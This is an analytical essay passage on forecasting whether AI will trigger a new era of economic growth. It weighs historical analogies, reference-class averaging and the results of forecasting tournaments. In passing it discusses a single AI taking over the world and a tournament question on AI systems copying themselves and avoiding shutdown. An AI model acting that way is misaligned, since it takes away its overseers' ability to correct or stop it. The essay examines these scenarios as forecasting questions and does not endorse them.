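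Paul Bartha, another philosopher, offers a more flexible test. We first state the connection that produced the result in the known case, which may be a cause, a strong correlation or a mathematical proof. We then ask whether the same connection could hold in the new case or whether some known difference would break it, ignoring differences that don't affect it.

An extra similarity can weaken an analogy. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. The analogy gives more support to life on ancient Mars than on Mars today, even though Mars today is as cold as Antarctica and ancient Mars was warmer. This is because cold makes life harder, and the Antarctic microbes survive in spite of it.

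An analogy can support the conclusion that an idea deserves investigation or the conclusion that it has a certain probability. Hesse's theory is mainly about the first. A precedent that passes these tests may therefore show that a transition is worth taking seriously without establishing whether its chance is 2% or 20%.

### Testing farming, industry and the origin of life

Applying Bartha's test to farming and industry means explaining what made growth faster. Food had limited output until farming made it much easier to expand, and the move to coal did the same for energy. Human labour is one such limit in rich economies today, and machines that did the same work could remove it.

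This is a real causal similarity, and no known fact rules it out for AI. But it holds only if machines can also do the bottleneck tasks discussed earlier. Farming and industry therefore make faster growth from AI plausible, but they don't prove that machines can do those tasks.

We cannot infer from the similarity how much faster growth would be. After each transition, a different limit set the pace. For farmers, it was how quickly people could raise children and clear land. For an economy run by machines, it might be how quickly factories could produce chips or builders could put up power stations. Those limits are unrelated to the ones farmers faced, so there is no causal reason for the past speed-ups Hanson describes to repeat.

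The rise of industry is an even less certain guide to who would gain. One of Hanson's readers noted that no blacksmith invented industry and took over the world. But some countries gained a large advantage over others, and Europe came to dominate much of the world. If AI companies are like blacksmiths, some will get rich but none will rule the world. If they are like countries, a few may become very powerful, and one that is like a continent might dominate everyone else. We can't learn from the history of industry which comparison is right, because that depends on how easily one AI company can copy another's systems.

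The origin of life is the best precedent for a complete break with the past. Before life, stars and planets formed, but a star that burned longer did not pass on its advantage to other stars. Once molecules began to copy themselves with occasional errors, better copiers became more common and produced still better ones. Yudkowsky argues that nobody could have foreseen this by extending earlier trends, because nothing in the universe had accumulated improvements this way before. If AI systems can improve the process that improves them, improvements would accumulate in another new way, and past trends might again be a poor guide.

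Yudkowsky also calls the origin of life the "first world takeover", since all known life seems to descend from a single early form. This is a much weaker precedent for one AI taking over. By his own account, the first copying molecule spread as it did because nothing else on Earth was accumulating improvements, so it had nothing to share with, trade with or compete against. A new AI would face billions of people and many other AI systems, which could copy, bargain with or resist it. Replying that an AI might be so far ahead that its rivals hardly mattered would assume the conclusion the analogy was supposed to support.

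### Averaging over several classes

A forecaster who cannot choose between reference classes can take a weighted average of their rates. The table does this, using invented weights, for the chance of a third growth transition in the next hundred years. The 1% for prophecies assumes 100 failures and no successes, and the other two rates are the estimates given earlier for the last 12,000 years.

| Reference class | Chance in a century | Sceptic's weight | Equal weights | Believer's weight |
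|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophecies of a new world | 1% | 60% | 33.3% | 10% |
| Transitions per century | 1.7% | 30% | 33.3% | 30% |
| Transitions per doubling of output | 41% | 10% | 33.3% | 60% |
| **Weighted average** | | **5%** | **15%** | **25%** |

The sceptic's average is 0.6 × 1% + 0.3 × 1.7% + 0.1 × 41%, or about 5.2%. Almost four-fifths of that comes from doublings, the class the sceptic trusts least. With these three classes, the average can fall below 2% only if doublings get a weight of less than 2.5%. A forecaster who wants to justify a very low probability therefore has to be nearly certain that doublings are the wrong class, not just prefer another one.

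An equally weighted average depends on how the forecaster divides up the past, so equal weights are not neutral. Splitting the prophecies into religious, political and technological ones, each with a 1% chance, increases the number of classes from three to five and lowers the average from 15% to 9% without any new evidence. The classes also overlap. The per-century and per-doubling rates both come from farming and industry, so they are not independent evidence.

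The average makes sense only if each weight is the probability that its class gives the right chance for the case at hand. To set the weights, a forecaster has to make inside-view judgements about what causes transitions and whether those causes are still at work. They should give doublings a large weight if they think growth itself causes transitions, and a small one if they think falling birth rates have ended the old pattern.

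Stating the weights still helps, because it shows what a disagreement is about. The sceptic and the believer in the table use the same three rates, and their forecasts differ only because the sceptic gives doublings a weight of 10% and the believer gives them 60%. Evidence about causes could bring their forecasts closer together. If machines proved unable to do some essential kinds of work, the believer would have to lower the weight on doublings. If machines took over one kind of work after another and growth sped up as they did, the sceptic would have to raise it.

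## How have forecasters used the historical record, and how well have they done?

Economists who forecast growth to 2100 mostly extend the twentieth century. Davidson looked at the models behind these forecasts, including those climate researchers use. Most are of the standard kind described earlier, which assumes that technology improves at a constant rate. They also take population from outside projections, often the United Nations', so they cannot produce a transition.

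The survey of growth experts mentioned earlier, with its average forecast of 2.1% a year, has a similar weakness. The organisers showed the experts only twentieth-century growth rates, first asked them about recent American growth, and gave them no chance to comment on outcomes they thought less than 10% likely. An expert could have given explosive growth a 9% chance and the survey would not have detected it, though Davidson doubts that any did. The experts rated their expertise at 6 out of 10 on average, where 5 meant someone who had studied the subject without specialising in it. Their answers show what they considered normal growth, but give little evidence of how likely they thought a break from it was.

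Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra started from trends in computing and reached a very different forecast. She estimated about a 50% chance by 2050, and an 80% chance by 2100, of AI that would make the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, tried to find out whether people who disagreed this much could persuade one another. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 participants. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The others were superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on political and economic questions that resolved quickly.

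Participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their answers. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay a prize, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. They also paid for persuasive explanations.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* gives the estimates for extinction caused by AI as 3% for specialists and 0.38% for superforecasters.

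One question about economic upheaval asked whether world output in any year before 2100 would be more than 15% above its previous peak, which is half the threshold for explosive growth. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the median superforecaster gave this a 2.75% chance and the median expert 19%. The median among the five AI specialists who answered was 25%.

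Superforecasters gave a 75% chance that by 2100 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about advanced AI, would say that artificial general intelligence existed. They still reached only 2.75% because they thought it would raise growth much less than the specialists expected.

These figures seem to depend heavily on how the question was worded. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave growth above 15% a 3.8% chance by 2070 but only 3% by 2100. Experts as a whole said 16% and 10%, and AI specialists said 15% and 5%. These answers are inconsistent, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. One question described "transformative AI" and the other asked only about output, which seems to have changed the answers by up to a factor of three.

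Wording matters even more for very small probabilities. When the institute surveyed the public, people who gave odds, such as 1 in 1,000, put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. Specialists and superforecasters are probably less affected by wording, but nobody had tested them this way.

### Four months of argument

Few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically. It makes more sense if they were looking for support for what they already believed, with little risk of soon being proved wrong. Consistent with this, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

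The format may also have contributed. Participants argued mainly in written comments, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten the details. About half of the specialists and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. Among the specialists, 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore come from who chose to take part.

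In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more time. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls among 11 "concerned" specialists and 11 "sceptics"; nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups learned to summarise the other's arguments well.

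Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI.

Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work by 2100. They differed over what usually happens next. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from an earlier arrival of a more intelligent species, when large mammals died out on most continents as humans spread.

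This is the reference class problem again. The sceptics' class is huge, since it includes almost every decade on record, but no machine in any of those decades could outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. The concerned group's class has causes more like those of the present case. But most of its examples come from the spread of a single species, humans, and the mammals that went extinct had not built their rivals and could not influence how they behaved. Neither base rate justifies the confidence that a forecast of 0.12% or 20% seems to imply.

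The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, so a large part of the disagreement was about speed.

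The participants also searched for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. AI's economic effects over the next few years also seemed unlikely to change many minds.

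### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the results AI systems later achieved. Three of these results are scores on standard tests: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts).

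| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Specialists gave the actual Olympiad outcome nearly four times as much probability as superforecasters did. But the four results are closer to one surprise than to four, because the same general improvement in language models lies behind all of them.

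Forecasters sometimes overestimate change, as they did with climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and specialists expected 600,000, but the machines removed about 10,000. Much of economic growth, like these technologies, requires people to build expensive plants, so these errors are a reason to be wary of forecasting growth from test scores.

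Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. The typical member of each group did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than most individuals' forecasts, and perhaps slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but it did not beat extending the trend.

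The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur, or quantities that change slowly. Over two or three years, a forecaster who always expects continuity will usually outperform others, so the rules' success is weak evidence about transitions.

### Why the surprise in capability does not settle the forecast of growth

Superforecasters were wrong about the Olympiad, but that does not mean they are also wrong about economic upheaval. The growth question runs until 2100, and no event so far has contradicted their answer. An AI system can also solve Olympiad problems without anyone reorganising a factory, a hospital or a building site around it.

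In the follow-up survey, superforecasters gave a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI would be able to replace all human labour, or would transform the world as deeply. They gave a 3.8% chance of growth above 15% by the same date. If such growth would require such AI, the AI's arrival should raise their forecast of that growth from 3.8% to about 29% (3.8 ÷ 13). For experts as a whole, the same calculation gives 64%. Both results are rough because they are ratios of group medians.

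Progress in capability bears mainly on the first of these steps. If it made superforecasters certain that the AI would arrive by 2070, but taught them nothing new about economics, their forecast for growth would rise from about 4% to 29%. The results so far justify part of that rise. To go beyond 29%, they would need evidence that capable machines speed up the whole economy.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

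The most detailed recent evidence comes from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants forecast American growth twice, first taking everything into account and then assuming that AI made rapid progress by 2030.

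In the "rapid" scenario, AI systems surpass people at most intellectual and physical tasks, doing them as cheaply and reliably as people do now, and AI researchers do years of work in months or days. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 12.6%. The table shows the median forecasts of yearly growth.

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid progress | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid progress |
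|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The typical economist expects the American economy to grow more slowly in the late 2040s than the 4.06% a year it averaged from 1951 to 1973, even if machines surpass people at most tasks by 2030. The economists' main reason was that new technologies spread slowly. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, each of which took decades to have a measurable effect on productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

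The economists' examples all come from within the industrial era, and none of them raised growth for long beyond what that era had already seen. A forecaster who uses only these examples will never predict a new era. They would still be the right comparison if AI turns out to be another technology that helps people work. They fit the "rapid" scenario badly, because neither electricity nor computers could do most of the jobs people do.

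The medians don't show how uncertain the forecasters were. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full range of answers for the late 2040s under rapid progress, the result gave a 10% probability to growth above 8.4%. They capped the pooled answers at 10% growth, although some AI experts had forecast much more, so the published ranges don't show how likely respondents thought explosive growth was. They also found that people disagreed about long-run outcomes mainly because they expected different economic effects from the same AI, and much less because they expected AI to advance at different speeds. The sample is also a weakness, since only about 3% of the specialists they contacted completed the survey.

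AI researchers also separate capability from its effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the latest large survey of these researchers. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, thirteen years sooner than in a survey a year earlier, while their median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Slow adoption could account for some of the 69-year gap. But it would be hard to keep machines out of jobs for that long if they did every task better and more cheaply, so the gap may also arise because people answer differently when asked about jobs rather than tasks.

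In a podcast recorded in 2025, Sevilla and Edelman of the research group Epoch AI instead extended recent trends in computing power, investment and revenue. AI companies' revenue was then tens of billions of dollars a year and roughly tripling annually. They argued that if it only doubled each year until 2030, it would reach several hundred billion, enough to double the usual growth rate of about 2% in modern economies. They thought economic growth could reach 10% a year by 2035, and that their method would break down by 2040.

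Sevilla and Edelman gave too little support for the step from revenue to growth. The American economy produces about $30 trillion a year, so adding two percentage points to its growth rate takes an extra $600 billion of output every year. An industry whose sales doubled from $300 billion to $600 billion would add half of that, and less if customers cut other spending to pay for it. The rest would have to come from building data centres and chip factories, which Sevilla and Edelman also expect, or from customers who gain more from AI than they pay for it.

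Individual forecasts differ even more widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several. In its reading, the economist Daron Acemoglu's work implies that AI will add about 0.12 percentage points to yearly growth. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. Yudkowsky mainly expects growth of about 5% until AI suddenly kills everyone, so if he is right, people could not see the danger coming in growth statistics.

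### How far capability and output have diverged

American output grew by an average of 2.39% a year from 2021 to 2025, according to Karger and colleagues. World output has kept growing at roughly 3% a year, and American productivity is growing at about 1%. None of these rates is a break with the recent past.

AI capabilities have advanced much faster. By July 2025, AI systems had reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome both groups in the tournament had given less than a 10% chance. In the "slow" scenario in Karger and colleagues' survey, by 2030 AI handles half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. By late 2026, AI systems often finished programming tasks of that length.

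Forecasters who expected ordinary growth have been right so far, including many who were badly wrong about AI. The growth figures end in 2025 and would be weak evidence about an early transition anyway. An automated sector that doubles every year or two is almost invisible in total output while it is only 1% of the economy, as Christiano's arithmetic showed. Ordinary growth alongside capable AI is evidence against the view that such AI would raise growth at once, but it is not yet enough to distinguish a long delay from a permanent bottleneck.

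Sevilla and Edelman expect growth of perhaps 4% around 2030, close to what economists expect if AI progress is rapid. By 2035 they expect 10%, which almost no economist does, so the forecasts will be easier to tell apart by then.

### Forecasts that run for decades

Forecasts based on base rates have a good record where similar cases recur often, as with students' essays and ordinary floods. In the tournament, simple rules were hard to beat over two or three years.

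Hadshar notes that nobody has evaluated superforecasters over the decades that their AI forecasts cover, and that there is little evidence on the accuracy of long-range forecasts in general. Accuracy on short-range questions does not make up for this lack of evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their views about risks up to 2100, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were no more optimistic or pessimistic about the century than the least accurate.

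The growth models discussed earlier have been tested over longer periods, with mixed results. Von Foerster's formula worked for about thirty years before it failed, and only one of Hanson's two models successfully predicted the twentieth century from earlier data. But Hanson chose the form of both models after seeing that century, and one success and one failure from the same author cannot show which methods work.

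The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030 and will show whether accuracy over two or three years carries over to eight. They won't settle whether the superforecasters or the experts are right about growth by 2100, and the outcome in 2100 may not either. The superforecasters put the chance of growth above 15% in at least one year before then at 2.75%, and the experts put it at 19%. If no such year comes, that result is only 1.2 times as likely under the superforecasters' forecast as under the experts' (0.9725 ÷ 0.81). It would take about 13 independent questions of this kind, all resolving the same way, to favour the superforecasters by 10 to 1. If such a year does come, it will favour the experts by about 7 to 1.

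Nobody has a track record of forecasting transitions between growth eras. The last one began before anyone kept statistics on world output, and forecasters now take their base rates from the same two transitions they would need to test those rates on.
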